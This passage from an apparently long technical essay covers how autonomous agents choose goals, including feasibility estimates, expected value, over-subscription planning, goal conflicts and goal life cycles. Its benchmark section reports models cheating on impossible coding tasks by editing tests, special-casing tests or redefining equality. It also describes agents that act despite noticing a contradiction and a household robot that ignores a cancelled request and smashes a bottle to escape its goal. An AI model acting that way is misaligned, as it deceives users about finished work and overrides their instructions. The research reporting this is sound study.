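| Pick something up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
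| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The tally for each goal gave any new goal a success rate of 0. This estimate was correct for carnivores only because the agent trained with the tally never learnt to grow them.

MAGELLAN predicts success well for the easier goals, but its predictions for carnivore goals would be a poor basis for the acceptance rule. With an error of 0.30, it could give an estimate of 0.2 to a goal that the agent achieves half the time, and an agent with a threshold of 0.3 would wrongly reject that goal. MAGELLAN also misclassified a few carnivore goals as impossible, probably because the agent had not fully mastered them. It estimates what the agent can do at present, which is what matters if the agent must act now, but an agent with time to practise also needs to know whether it could learn to achieve the goal.

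A wrong estimate can also persist, because an agent that considers a goal hopeless won't collect the evidence that would correct it. To limit this, Gaven and colleagues had the agent choose all its goals at random at first, then reduced the random share to a fifth. Only one goal in 1,000 involves a carnivore, so at that share random choice would produce a carnivore goal about once in 5,000 attempts. That would be too many pointless attempts for an agent that manages a telecoms network, and some of them might interrupt a customer's service.

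MAGELLAN's representations also grouped impossible goals by the reason they were impossible. An engineer might use these groups to find out what is missing, which a probability alone doesn't show. But Little-Zoo is a simple world where actions always have the same effect and the agent can see everything. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their findings to real-world settings.

### Language-model agents and impossible tasks

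Researchers have begun to test whether language-model agents notice when they can't do a task. OSWorld (Tianbao Xie and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 369 tasks on computer desktops. Thirty are infeasible, for example because the program lacks the feature the user wants. An agent passes these by declaring that it can't do the task, so an agent that gave up on everything would score 8%, not far below the 12% the best model scored in the original tests.

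Newer benchmarks are stricter about what counts as recognizing that a task is impossible. In *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), an agent that operates a phone must tell the user the correct reason why the task is impossible, and any claim of success is a critical failure. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) scores both the agent's reasoning and its action from 0 to 2, with 0 for continuing as if the goal were achievable.

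Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created impossible tasks for *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* by having three models solve tasks from four existing benchmarks, then removing the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed that 95% of the 283 they checked were infeasible. The researchers then instructed nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it was not.

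The best model, GPT-5.5, wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average, and the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, on 73.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original, solvable tasks but wrongly continued on 54.6% of the impossible ones. Reasoning at length before answering helped two mid-sized Qwen models but made the largest one slightly worse, partly because that model tended to suggest outside services when it should have stopped.

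Dividing the work between two models, a planner and an executor, helped much more. The planner broke the task down and identified the capabilities it required before the executor used any tools. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B wrongly continued on 57.8% of the tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% when it planned and GPT-OSS-120B executed. Changing the planner made more difference than changing the executor. This suggests that even a rough plan can reveal a missing capability, so an agent should do a little planning before it chooses a goal. A planner that rejected every task would score 0%, however, so the 2.6% is an improvement only if the pair still accepts feasible tasks.

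Cheng and colleagues also measured how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) the models used when they continued. GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens when it stopped early and about 6,000 when it carried on and failed. Across the nine models, failing used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping. The extra tokens don't always justify stopping. If a completed task is worth 100,000 tokens to the user and a failed attempt wastes 4,700, the acceptance rule says to attempt any task with more than about a 4.5% chance of success. In these tests, however, the models could see which tools they had, so they should have estimated their chances as close to zero.

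Cheng and colleagues' finding that models correctly completed many of the impossible tasks is doubtful. They report 223 such completions for GPT-5.5 and suggest that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. But in every benchmark, GPT-5.5's count of correct completions equals the number of tasks on which it wrongly continued. If all of those runs had succeeded, there would have been no failed runs whose cost the researchers could measure. Memorisation may still have played a part, because in 91 of 100 cases the researchers checked by hand, the model answered without using any of the required tools.

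Besides missing tools, a contradictory instruction can make a task impossible. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, tested agents that operate phone apps from screenshots. In the test set, 822 instructions contradicted themselves, such as clicking the delete button to save a file. Another 874 contradicted the screen, such as clicking the red button when every button was blue. The remaining 1,800 were feasible. The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt that told the agent to check feasibility before acting. The table gives success rates in per cent without and with this prompt.

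| Agent | Feasible | Contradicts itself | Contradicts the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2 → 76.2 | 4.4 → 50.6 | 1.1 → 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7 → 67.2 | 31.5 → 58.5 | 11.5 → 42.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4 → 76.6 | 9.4 → 47.0 | 7.4 → 36.6 |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2 → 84.2 | 0.2 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.8 |

The prompt greatly improved GPT-5's scores without making it worse at feasible tasks, so an inability to recognise contradictions was not the main cause of its low scores without the prompt. AgentCPM-GUI, a model specialised for operating apps, was the best at feasible tasks but almost never stopped, with or without the prompt. The scoring is somewhat harsh, because an agent that scrolls down to look for a red button fails just like one that clicks a blue button. GPT-5 was about a year old when the paper appeared, so newer models may do better.

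Sometimes the agents mentioned the contradiction in their reasoning and then acted anyway. To address this, Huang and colleagues combined the prompt with a change to the model's internal activity. When that activity resembled the model's usual response to a contradictory instruction, they added a pattern that pushed the model towards stopping. This raised Qwen3-VL-32B's scores on the two types of impossible instruction to 84.2% and 71.4%, while its score on feasible tasks fell by one point. A feasibility test must therefore reliably influence the agent's choice of action.

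An agent may also respond to an impossible task by achieving something else that looks like success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for programming tasks so that no program could both follow the written specification and pass. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any model that passed had cheated. On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve realistic software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when a single expected result was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

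When an agent cheats this way, accepting an infeasible goal does much more harm than wasting tokens, because the user believes the work is finished and may build on it. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of simpler, single-file tasks with contradictory tests under a loose prompt, but on only 1% under a strict prompt with an instruction to stop. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, the strict prompt reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse on solvable tasks.

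In the standard set-up, a model that failed the tests got feedback and had to keep submitting solutions. Zhong and colleagues also tested a version in which the model could flag the task for a human, which ended the run immediately. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on solvable tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

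## Choosing one goal among the feasible ones

After an agent discards the goals it cannot pursue or is not allowed to pursue, it often has several left. In Sifakis's scheme, it compares them using its value system. Sifakis likens this to choosing between a train and a plane to the same city based on the time and money each takes. For a self-driving car, he suggests giving safety the highest priority and weighting comfort and efficiency according to the passenger's preferences. This combines two common rules, strict priority and a weighted sum. Neither rule accounts for the chance that a goal will fail, but a designer can account for it by using expected value.

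### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the agent ranks its values and compares its options on the top one, considering the next value only to break a tie. Economists call this ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. If safety ranks above comfort, no amount of comfort can make up for a loss of safety, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other.

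However, two risk estimates are almost never exactly equal. If the chance of an accident is 1.00 in a million on the way to station A and 1.01 in a million on the way to station B, the car has to go to A, even if B is an hour quicker. Comfort and efficiency would therefore hardly ever affect the choice.

The designer could tell the car to ignore small differences in risk, but this can make its choices go round in a circle. Say the car ignores any difference below 2 in a million and then takes the quicker route:

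| Route | Accidents per million trips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 30 |
| Y | 2.5 | 20 |
| Z | 4 | 10 |

Y beats X because it is quicker and the difference in risk is only 1.5. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because the difference in risk between them is 3. Every route loses to another, so the car's choice depends on the order in which it compares them. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that people sometimes choose in circles like this too.

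A fixed standard avoids the problem. If the car discards every route with a risk above 3 in a million and takes the quickest of the rest, it takes Y. But it then ignores differences in risk among the routes that meet the standard.

### Weighted sums

With a weighted sum, the agent scores each option on each value, multiplies the scores by weights and adds up the results. This requires an exchange rate between values. *What is an intelligent system?* lists travel time, safety, comfort, fuel and tolls as measures of how well a car has chosen its route. To add minutes to euros, somebody has to decide what a minute is worth. At €0.50 a minute, a route that takes ten minutes longer and saves €4 in tolls is a bad choice, but at €0.30 it is a good one. Sifakis and colleagues acknowledge that matching different scales of value is a technical problem in giving an agent a human-like value system.

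A weighted sum can also make a compromise impossible to select. Suppose one route scores 10 for comfort and 0 for efficiency, a second scores 0 for comfort and 10 for efficiency, and a third scores 4 for each. If the weights add to 1, the third route always gets 4, and one of the others always gets at least 5. A passenger who prefers the third route can't get it by changing the weights. The car would need a different rule, such as choosing the route whose lowest score is highest.

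### Expected value

Let p be the chance that the agent achieves a goal, b the benefit if it does, and c the cost of trying. The expected value is

p × b − c.

This formula assumes that the cost is the same whether or not the agent succeeds, that failure does no further damage, and that costs and benefits are in the same units. It also treats a guaranteed gain of 50 as equal to a 50% chance of gaining 100.

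Sifakis describes a car that drops below 15% charge and can go to station A, station B or its base. He gives no other numbers, so those in this table are illustrative.

| Goal | Chance of success | Benefit | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge at station A | 0.95 | 100 | 30 | 65 |
| Charge at station B | 0.60 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Charge at the base | 0.99 | 100 | 45 | 54 |

The car should go to station A. Station B has the lowest cost, but that doesn't make up for a 40% chance of leaving without a charge. The base is the most reliable, but compared with A, going there adds 15 to the cost and only 4 to the expected benefit.

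### Feasibility as a filter or as a weight

In this calculation, the chance of success is a weight, so a low chance counts against a goal, but a high benefit or a low cost can make up for it. A designer could also use the chance of success as a filter. If the car may only choose goals with a chance of at least 0.97, only the base qualifies, and the car goes there even though the base's expected value is 11 lower than A's.

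The filter's choice may well be right, because the formula left out the consequences of running out of charge. Let L be the extra loss if the attempt fails and the car is stranded. Station A is then worth 65 − 0.05L and the base 54 − 0.01L, so the base is better if L is more than 275. A car that counts being stranded as a loss of 300, for example, would make the same choice as the filter.

The two cars may choose different goals when circumstances change. If roadworks raise the cost of reaching the base from 45 to 200, the first car still goes there because the filter ignores cost, while the second goes to A. If the base closes, the first car has no goals left and has to call for help, although A would probably have worked. However, an engineer can check a filter on its own, as with norms, which helps if the agent's estimates of benefit are less reliable than its estimates of its chances.

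In the private-line example, the agent removes goals it can't achieve, then weighs the feasibility of the remaining ones together with their value. Sifakis and colleagues don't give a formula for this, and an engineer who wrote one could easily count the chance of success twice. If charging at station B were free, its expected value would be 60, compared with 54 for the base. Multiplying each by its chance of success again, as a separate feasibility score, would give 36 for B and about 53 for the base, reversing their order.

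The third goal for the private line, new hardware for element 4, gets a low feasibility score because an engineer has to install it, although the installation would probably succeed. The agent could compare the goals more accurately if it counted the engineer's time and the delay as drawbacks, separately from feasibility.

### Which goal to try first

If the car has enough charge to drive on from a broken charger, it does better to try B first, even though A is the best choice for a single attempt. Going to B and then, if necessary, to A has an expected value of 50 + 0.4 × 65 = 76, while starting at A with B in reserve gives 65 + 0.05 × 50 = 67.5.

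The economist Martin Weitzman published a general rule for such searches in 1979. When all the options have the same benefit and each is worth trying, the rule is to start with the one that has the lowest cost divided by probability of success, c/p. This ratio is about 17 for B, 32 for A and 45 for the base. The rule assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely and that each option's cost stays the same, but the drive to A may be longer from B than from where the car is now.

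A car with charge to spare should therefore start with B, while a car that can reach only one charger should choose A. Sifakis's proactive module outputs a single goal. To choose that goal correctly, the module would need information about which other goals would still be available if it failed.

### How people weigh desirability and feasibility

In the 1980s, the psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people choosing a goal weigh how desirable it is against how feasible it is, and that once they commit to it, they think mainly about when, where and how to act. They compared the moment of commitment to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, after which he could not turn back. Sifakis's scheme separates Choice Making from Planning in a similar way.

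This describes what people consider, but it doesn't imply that they multiply the chance of success by the benefit. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope found in 1998 that people give more weight to desirability when an event is far off and to feasibility when it is close. That may be why someone agrees in January to give a talk in June and regrets it in May. An agent that uses expected value weighs feasibility the same at any distance, so it should be less prone to this mistake, but it can still overcommit if its estimates for distant events are too optimistic.

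### Checking feasibility after value

A program from the mid-1990s shows a cost-benefit calculation in full. It simulates a household robot whose power is running low. The robot has one stored plan for recharging: free itself from anything it is attached to, go to the charger, put down whatever it is holding, switch the charger off, plug itself in, switch the charger on and wait until the power meter reads full. The program then works through these steps:

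1. It checks the plan's hard constraints, which are conditions the robot can't bring about itself. The robot has no reason to believe that the charger is broken or that its battery is already full, so the plan passes.
2. It adds up the cost of each action and gets 76.04. (Costs and benefits that come later count for less.)
3. It estimates the benefit at 209.73, which leaves a net value of 133.69.
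4. It compares the resources the plan needs with those the robot has. The plan takes 48 units of energy out of 50, and 649 seconds out of 50,400.

The program determines that the plan is feasible and selects it, so part of the feasibility test comes after the valuation. If the program applies every test to every plan before it chooses, the order doesn't affect the result, because a plan has to pass all of them. The order does affect how much work the program does.

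Suppose an agent has 20 candidate goals, half of them feasible, and that a feasibility check takes 10 seconds and a valuation takes 0.1 seconds. Checking all the goals and then valuing the ten that pass takes 201 seconds. Valuing all 20 and then checking them from the best downwards until one passes takes about 21 seconds on average and finds the same goal. An agent that gives up after the first failed check may miss a good feasible goal.

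But an agent often can't value a goal until it has a plan for it. The household robot, for example, gets its cost of 76.04 by adding up the costs of the steps in a plan it has already found. An agent can avoid planning for every goal by first giving each one an optimistic value, based on its lowest possible cost. It then looks for a plan for the most promising goal and works out that goal's true value. It can stop as soon as it finds a goal whose true value is higher than the optimistic value of every goal it hasn't checked.

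The program has two weaknesses. It treats a plan with a negative net value as infeasible, so it doesn't distinguish a plan that can't work from one that isn't worth the effort. It also ignores how narrowly a plan passes. If a plan needs an estimated 48 units and the robot has 50, an estimate that is 5% too low would leave the robot without power before it finished, but the plan's net value would be the same if the robot had 500 units.

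### Choosing several goals at once

A meta-goal requires achieving only one of its goals. But an agent often has many worthwhile goals and can't achieve them all. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) describes this problem at NASA, where telescopes get more requests than they can fulfil and geologists want a Mars rover to visit more rocks than its energy allows. Most planning programs at the time expected a fixed set of goals and reported failure if they couldn't achieve all of them.

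The usual solution was to go through the goals from most to least important and add each one that still fitted. This works reasonably well for a satellite that needs little time to turn between targets, but badly for a rover, because the resources needed to reach a rock depend on where the rover was before.

In one of Smith's examples, a rover has 8 units of energy. Driving to either of two rocks takes 4 units, and driving between them takes 2. The rover could take a sample at rock 1 for 3 units and a picture at either rock for 1. With its 8 units, it can either take both the sample and the picture at rock 1 or photograph both rocks. Adding up the energy each goal needs separately (7, 5 and 5 units, including the drive) would suggest that it can achieve only one, because that counts the drive from the start once for each goal.

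Smith treats this choice as an orienteering problem, in which a salesman with a fixed amount of petrol tries to collect as much prize money as possible from a network of cities. The rocks and experiments are the cities, and their scientific value is the prize money. The solution suggests which experiments to do and in what order, and an ordinary planner then works out the details. The planner is still needed because experiments can affect each other in other ways. For instance, two may both require the rover to extend its arm, which it needs to do only once. If an instrument takes a lot of energy to warm up, Smith includes two copies of the network, one with the instrument on and one with it off.

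Smith's rover has an energy budget, and any energy left at the end has no value. *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* (van den Briel et al., 2004) focuses instead on *net benefit*, the total value of the goals achieved minus the cost of the plan (here, energy). The two objectives can lead to different choices. Suppose the sample is worth 10 and each picture 4, in units of energy. With a budget of 8, the best plan is the sample and picture at rock 1, worth 14. Without a budget, a rover maximising net benefit should also photograph rock 2, because that uses 3 more units and adds 4. If the picture at rock 1 were worth only 0.5, a rover with a budget would still use its last unit of energy to take it, but a rover maximising net benefit would not.

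A budget makes sense if unused resources are worthless, like tonight's telescope time, while net benefit makes sense if the agent can save them for something else. Net benefit also requires value and cost to be in the same units, which a budget doesn't. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) also describes a mixture of the two, in which the agent picks the lowest-cost plan among those with the highest value within the budget. This is strict priority again, with value first and cost as the tie-breaker.

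Finding the best plan is, in general, PSPACE-complete in both versions, as in ordinary planning. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning*, which assumes a limited cost budget, the budget version becomes easier if all goals have the same value and all actions the same cost, but the net-benefit version does not. Approximate methods can reduce the computation. van den Briel et al. compared a planner based on integer programming, a standard optimisation method, with two planners that use rules of thumb to guide their search. The two rule-of-thumb planners found plans of comparable quality with a small fraction of the computation.

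A budget can also shrink after the agent has made its plan. In *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026) consider cases where the agent may only delete actions from the plan, not add or reorder them. This might apply when engineers have approved a list of network changes and the time for carrying them out is then cut. The agent drops the actions that serve the least valuable goals and makes sure the remaining actions still work. This problem is NP-complete, so it is probably easier than planning from scratch, though still hard in the worst case.

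Choosing a goal for several needs together could also help the car with a low battery and an old map. Suppose charging at a station costs 30, updating the map at a garage costs 40, and the depot does both for 50. If the car deals with each need separately, it chooses the station and the garage, for a total cost of 70, even though the depot is the cheapest way to meet both needs.

### Building towers before a deadline

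Kondrakunta and Cox, in *Autonomous Goal Selection Operation for Agent Based Architectures*, tested whether an agent does better when it selects its goals by benefit and cost. In their simulation, an agent has to build between one and seven towers, each one to seven blocks high, before a deadline. A finished tower scores one point per block, and an unfinished one scores nothing. Taller towers take disproportionately long to build:

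| Height | Estimated time | Points per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 13.4 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 22.4 | 0.31 |

The agent lists the combinations of towers that it could finish in time and picks the one with the most points. It then builds those towers in order of points per unit of time, which means the lowest first. Kondrakunta and Cox used 30 sets of towers to compare this agent with one that builds towers in the order in which it receives them.

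In one example, the agents receive towers of height 4, 2, 5 and 3, with a deadline of 10. The simple agent builds the 4 and the 2 and has no time for another, so it gets 6 of the 14 possible points. The selecting agent gets 7 because it compares whole combinations and builds the 4 and the 3. An agent that always took the tower with the highest ratio, shown in the last column of the table, would build the 2 and the 3, run out of time for the 4, and get only 5 points.

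When the estimates were exact, the selecting agent never did worse than the simple one. Kondrakunta and Cox then made the actual times and points differ at random from the estimates, and in some tests they also varied the deadline. The table shows the approximate share of the possible points each agent got with a deadline of 10.

| Random variation | Selecting agent | Simple agent |
|---|---|---|
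| Times and points up to 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Times and points up to 50% | just over 45% | 40% |
| Times and points up to 20%, deadline up to 50% | 55% | just under 45% |
| Times, points and deadline up to 50% | over 50% | just over 40% |

The selecting agent stayed ahead on average, but it sometimes lost. In one case the towers had heights 4, 1 and 2, and both agents expected to finish all three, but the work took longer than that. The selecting agent had left the tallest tower until last and didn't finish it, so it got 3.3 points. The simple agent had started with the tallest and got 5.5. An agent that isn't sure it will have time for everything should be careful about leaving its most valuable goal until last.

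The simple agent is a weak baseline because it ignores both points and time. Comparing the selection method with an agent that always builds the tallest tower it can finish would have been a better test. The method also has to consider every combination of towers, which is easy with seven towers (128 combinations) but not with 30 (about a billion).

An agent that needs only one goal can also choose badly if it ranks goals by the ratio of benefit to cost. In the charging example, station B gives an expected benefit of 6 per unit of cost, against about 3 for A and 2 for the base. But the car needs only one charge, so it gains nothing from being able to charge more times at B for the same total cost. It should instead compare benefit minus cost, which is highest for A.

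### Values that cannot be compared

All these rules assume that the agent can rank any two options or call them equal. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, deny that this is always possible. For example, a care robot might have to choose between checking on an elderly woman every hour and leaving her alone for three hours, which she prefers. The first option is better for her safety and the second for her privacy, and perhaps neither is better overall.

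The two options aren't equal either. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better option, so leaving her alone for three and a quarter hours would have to be better than looking in every hour. But the extra 15 minutes of privacy don't seem to decide the matter. Weighted sums and expected values can't represent this, because they give each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Strict priority would require always putting safety first or always putting privacy first.

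Philosophers disagree about whether such values are incomparable or whether people don't know how they compare. The practical problem for a robot is similar either way, and it can still rule out any option that is worse than another in one respect and no better in any. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) recommends a similar approach for planners that don't know which optional goals a user would rather achieve. The planner should return every plan for which no other plan achieves the same goals and more. The user can then choose from the list, which can contain up to 252 plans with 10 optional goals and up to 184,756 with 20.

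*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) assumes that users can't easily express their preferences as a formula, and shows them which properties of a plan depend on each other. For example, a user who learns that a quiet afternoon rules out hourly checks can decide which to give up without looking at hundreds of plans.

If nobody is available to ask, the robot could pick any of the remaining options, but it should remember what it picked. Otherwise it might switch from three hours of privacy to hourly checks, because neither is better, and later from hourly checks to two hours of privacy, for the same reason. It would end up with an option clearly worse than its first. The robot can avoid this simply by never switching to an option worse than one it has already given up.

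### When a goal helps the agent and harms others

A goal can benefit one party and harm another. Sifakis and colleagues have the agent work out one balance of values for itself and another for its environment, but they don't specify when harm to the environment should make the agent reject a goal.

Suppose station A is in a narrow street, where a charging car delays other drivers, a harm of 20 to them. Charging at the base delays nobody. A car that considers only harm to itself still chooses A, which is worth 65 against 54 for the base. If it gives harm to others the same weight as harm to itself, A is worth 45 and the base is better. The car should choose the base if it gives harm to others more than 55% of the weight it gives harm to itself.

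Adding up harms and benefits in this way has the well-known drawback that a large enough benefit to the car outweighs the harm to other drivers. If charging at A were worth 200 to the car, that harm would no longer affect the choice, although the other drivers would be just as late and would get nothing in return. Economists have debated since the 1930s whether a change counts as an improvement when the winners could compensate the losers but don't. Ruling out every goal that leaves others worse off overall would protect the drivers, but it would also rule out almost everything a car does, because any car on a busy road slows others down a little. Limiting how much harm a goal may do seems more workable, although a thousand cars that each stay just below the limit can still block a city.

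Even a selfish agent has a reason to consider other agents, because it could lose their trust, but this reason doesn't apply when nobody can trace the harm to it. A network agent that moves a line to a new route may use up spare capacity that other customers would need in an emergency. They will probably never find out, so its reputation won't suffer. A designer who wants the agent to avoid such harm has to make it weigh the harm separately from its reputation when it chooses a goal.

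It also matters who sets the weights. A passenger can reasonably decide how much comfort to give up for speed, since the passenger experiences both. But the passenger has an interest in setting the weight for other drivers' delays to zero, so someone who also answers to those drivers, such as a regulator, should set that weight.

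## Fitting a new goal in with the goals already held

A car that has just chosen to charge at station B also has to get its passenger to a train, fetch someone else at six, and avoid collisions throughout. It chose B by comparing it only with other ways to charge, so charging there may still conflict with its other goals.

In Sifakis's scheme, the new goal joins the pending goals of the reactive module. Goal Management then finds the goals that apply in the current state. Stopping before the stop line, for example, applies only when the car is approaching a stop sign. Goals that apply at the same time can contradict one another, so Goal Management looks for a maximum set without conflicts. Sifakis and colleagues leave open whether "maximum" means the most goals or the most valuable ones.

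### Conflicts between two goals

Suppose the network agent that decided to move the slow private line has four goals for tonight, with these illustrative values:

| Goal | Value | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Move the line to a route through elements 2 and 5 | 8 | the update and the test |
| Update the software on element 2 | 5 | the move |
| Test the link between elements 2 and 5 | 4 | the move |
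| Back up the settings of element 7 | 3 | nothing |

One can draw this as a graph, with a point for each goal and a line between any two that conflict. The agent wants the set of points with the highest total value and no line between any two of them, which mathematicians call a maximum-weight independent set. Let wᵢ be the value of goal i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the agent keeps the goal and 0 if not. The agent then has to maximise

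w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every conflicting pair i and j.

The most valuable set here is the update, the test and the backup, worth 12. An agent that picked goals in order of value, highest first, would choose the move and the backup, worth 11. If the move were worth 10, the second set would be the most valuable, at 13, but the first would still have the most goals.

This problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to solve every large case quickly. Even guaranteeing a result close to the best is hard in general. But 20 goals have only about a million combinations, which a computer can check one by one. Some large cases are also easy, such as when goals conflict only because each requires the same machine for a fixed period. A standard scheduling method then quickly finds the best set.

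In the example, the agent leaves out the new route because two routine jobs are together worth more, so the line stays slow. The need remains, and tomorrow the agent might choose the same route and leave it out again. It would do better to consider its other ways of meeting the need. Suppose raising the line's priority is worth only 6 but conflicts with nothing. Choice Making ranks the new route higher, at 8, when it compares the two alone. But the agent could combine the higher priority with the update, the test and the backup, for a total of 18.

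The agent could find this combination by putting every feasible goal from the meta-goal into the graph, with lines between them so that it picks at most one. Alternatively, Choice Making could consult the list of current goals, which the 2025 architecture stores as part of the agent's state. But Sifakis and colleagues describe Choice Making as passing on a single goal, and they don't specify what happens if Goal Management leaves that goal out.

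### Conflicts among three or more

A graph of pairs cannot represent every conflict. Suppose an agent has 10 units of energy and three goals that need 4 units each. Any two need 8, so no pair conflicts and the graph has no lines. All three need 12. An agent that relied on the graph would keep all three and run out of energy during the last one. It needs a further condition on the whole set:

4x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 10.

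Adding up what each goal needs on its own can also make a set of goals look impossible when it isn't. The goals of Smith's rover shared a trip, for example, so adding up their separate needs would count that trip more than once. The agent can be sure of the total need only by planning for the goals together.

Sifakis and colleagues instead have Planning compute a policy for each goal in the set. Two policies could each rely on the last free port on element 2. In the 2026 version, the agent settles some of these clashes just before acting. If one plan requires hard braking and another gentle steering, the agent uses its value system to decide. This works when the next actions clash, but the agent with 10 units of energy would achieve two goals without such a clash before discovering the shortage.

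Other agents' goals can also conflict with a new goal. The 2025 architecture has a Goal Coordination function that exchanges goals with other agents and looks for conflicts, where one agent's goal hinders another's, and synergies, where it helps. The agent may then revise its own goals. Sifakis and colleagues don't specify which agent should give way. If two network agents need the same link, each might withdraw to let the other use it, see that the link is free, and claim it again. Sifakis warns that systems of many agents can get stuck in loops like this even if each agent is safe on its own.

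### How invariant goals restrict the set

An invariant goal, such as avoiding collisions, has to restrict which sets of goals the agent may consider. If it were just another point in the graph with a high value, enough errands could outweigh it. A set is acceptable only if some plan achieves all its transient goals and keeps every invariant goal satisfied at every step.

Whether two goals conflict depends on the agent's invariants as well as on the goals themselves. Suppose the agent with 10 units must always keep 3 in reserve. It can then spend only 7, so any two of its 4-unit goals conflict.

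To apply Sifakis's rule that a plan must keep the transient goals achievable, a planner has to check that the goals remain achievable together. With 10 units and no reserve, each of the three goals is achievable alone, so a planner that checked them one at a time would pass them all.

Invariants can also conflict with each other. Sifakis's examples include keeping resource use within limits and keeping performance above a threshold. During a surge in traffic, a network may be unable to do both, even if it drops its transient goals. For such cases, the designer has to decide in advance which invariant takes priority, as with conflicting norms.

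Sifakis argues that reinforcement learning can handle transient goals to some extent but not invariant ones, because it maximises expected reward and an agent may break a constraint in a state it has never met. This is a fair criticism of standard reinforcement learning. A designer can add a separate filter that blocks unsafe actions, but the guarantee then comes from the filter, not the learning.

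Sifakis and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for networks. A trusted monitor watches the AI system that controls the network. If the monitor detects a threat to a critical property, a switch hands control to a simpler trusted system, which may perform less well, until the AI system recovers. The monitor has to predict how the AI system's decisions will affect the network, which may be nearly as hard as making good decisions.

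### The life cycle of a goal

An agent can put off a goal that doesn't fit now instead of abandoning it. The network agent could move the line tonight and update element 2 tomorrow. To do this, it has to keep track of which goals it is pursuing and which it has put off.

A stack is a simple way to keep track of goals. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes an agent that puts each new goal on top of a stack, unless the same goal is already there, and pursues whichever goal is on top. The goal it was pursuing becomes "deferred" but keeps its place in the stack, so the agent can return to it after finishing the new one. Because the agent selects a goal only when it finishes one or forms one, it doesn't keep switching between competing goals. But the newest goal takes priority even if an older one is more important. For example, a car with 3% charge would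 interrupt its drive to the charger if it formed the goal of cleaning its windows.

James Harland and colleagues set out a more detailed life cycle in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (2014), which uses a Mars rover as an example. A goal can be in one of four states, illustrated here with a rover that collects rocks:

| State | What the agent does with the goal | Example |
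|---|---|---|
| Pending | Holds it without acting on it | Collect rock 2, while the rover is busy with rock 1 |
| Active | Carries out a plan for it | Collect rock 1 |
| Suspended | Pauses it | Collect rock 1, during a dust storm |
| Waiting | Watches for a reason to act | Keep the battery above 20% |

The goal of collecting a rock moves from pending to active, and ends when the rover succeeds or gives up. If the rover suspends the goal, it can later resume it or return it to pending and reconsider it. The battery goal is a maintenance goal, which moves from pending to waiting. If the charge drops below 20%, or the rover predicts that it will, the battery goal becomes active and creates a new goal to recharge. Afterwards, the battery goal returns to waiting.

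A maintenance goal therefore works much like one of Sifakis's operating conditions. It would suit the private line, whose latency limit looked like both an operating condition and an invariant goal. The agent could always hold the limit as a goal and start looking for a remedy when latency approached it.

Harland and colleagues also distinguish dropping a goal from aborting it. An agent that drops a goal stops pursuing it, whereas one that aborts it cleans up first. A rover with its drill in a rock has to pull the drill out before it drives away, even if collecting the sample is no longer its goal. Suspending a goal may require similar precautions.

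The life cycle specifies which changes are possible, but a designer must decide when the agent should make them. Otherwise a pending goal might never become active. Leask's doctoral thesis *GROVE*, on how agents revise their intentions, cites Wobcke's finding that agents modelled on the Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI program, can put off a goal indefinitely. They may always execute their most valuable plan and never get to a less valuable one. An agent that repeatedly picks the most valuable set of goals can do the same. Computer schedulers commonly address this problem by raising a task's priority the longer it waits.

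### When to give a goal up

In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined a persistent goal as one that an agent drops only when it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. They illustrated the difficulty of getting commitment right with a household robot called Willie:

1. Willie agrees to bring its owner a beer, but decides to do something else. The owner returns it to the manufacturer for lack of commitment.
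2. The repaired Willie agrees to bring a beer. The owner then says never mind, but Willie brings it anyway.
3. After another repair, Willie fetches the last beer in the house and deliberately smashes the bottle. Its specification lets it drop an impossible goal, and it has just made this one impossible.

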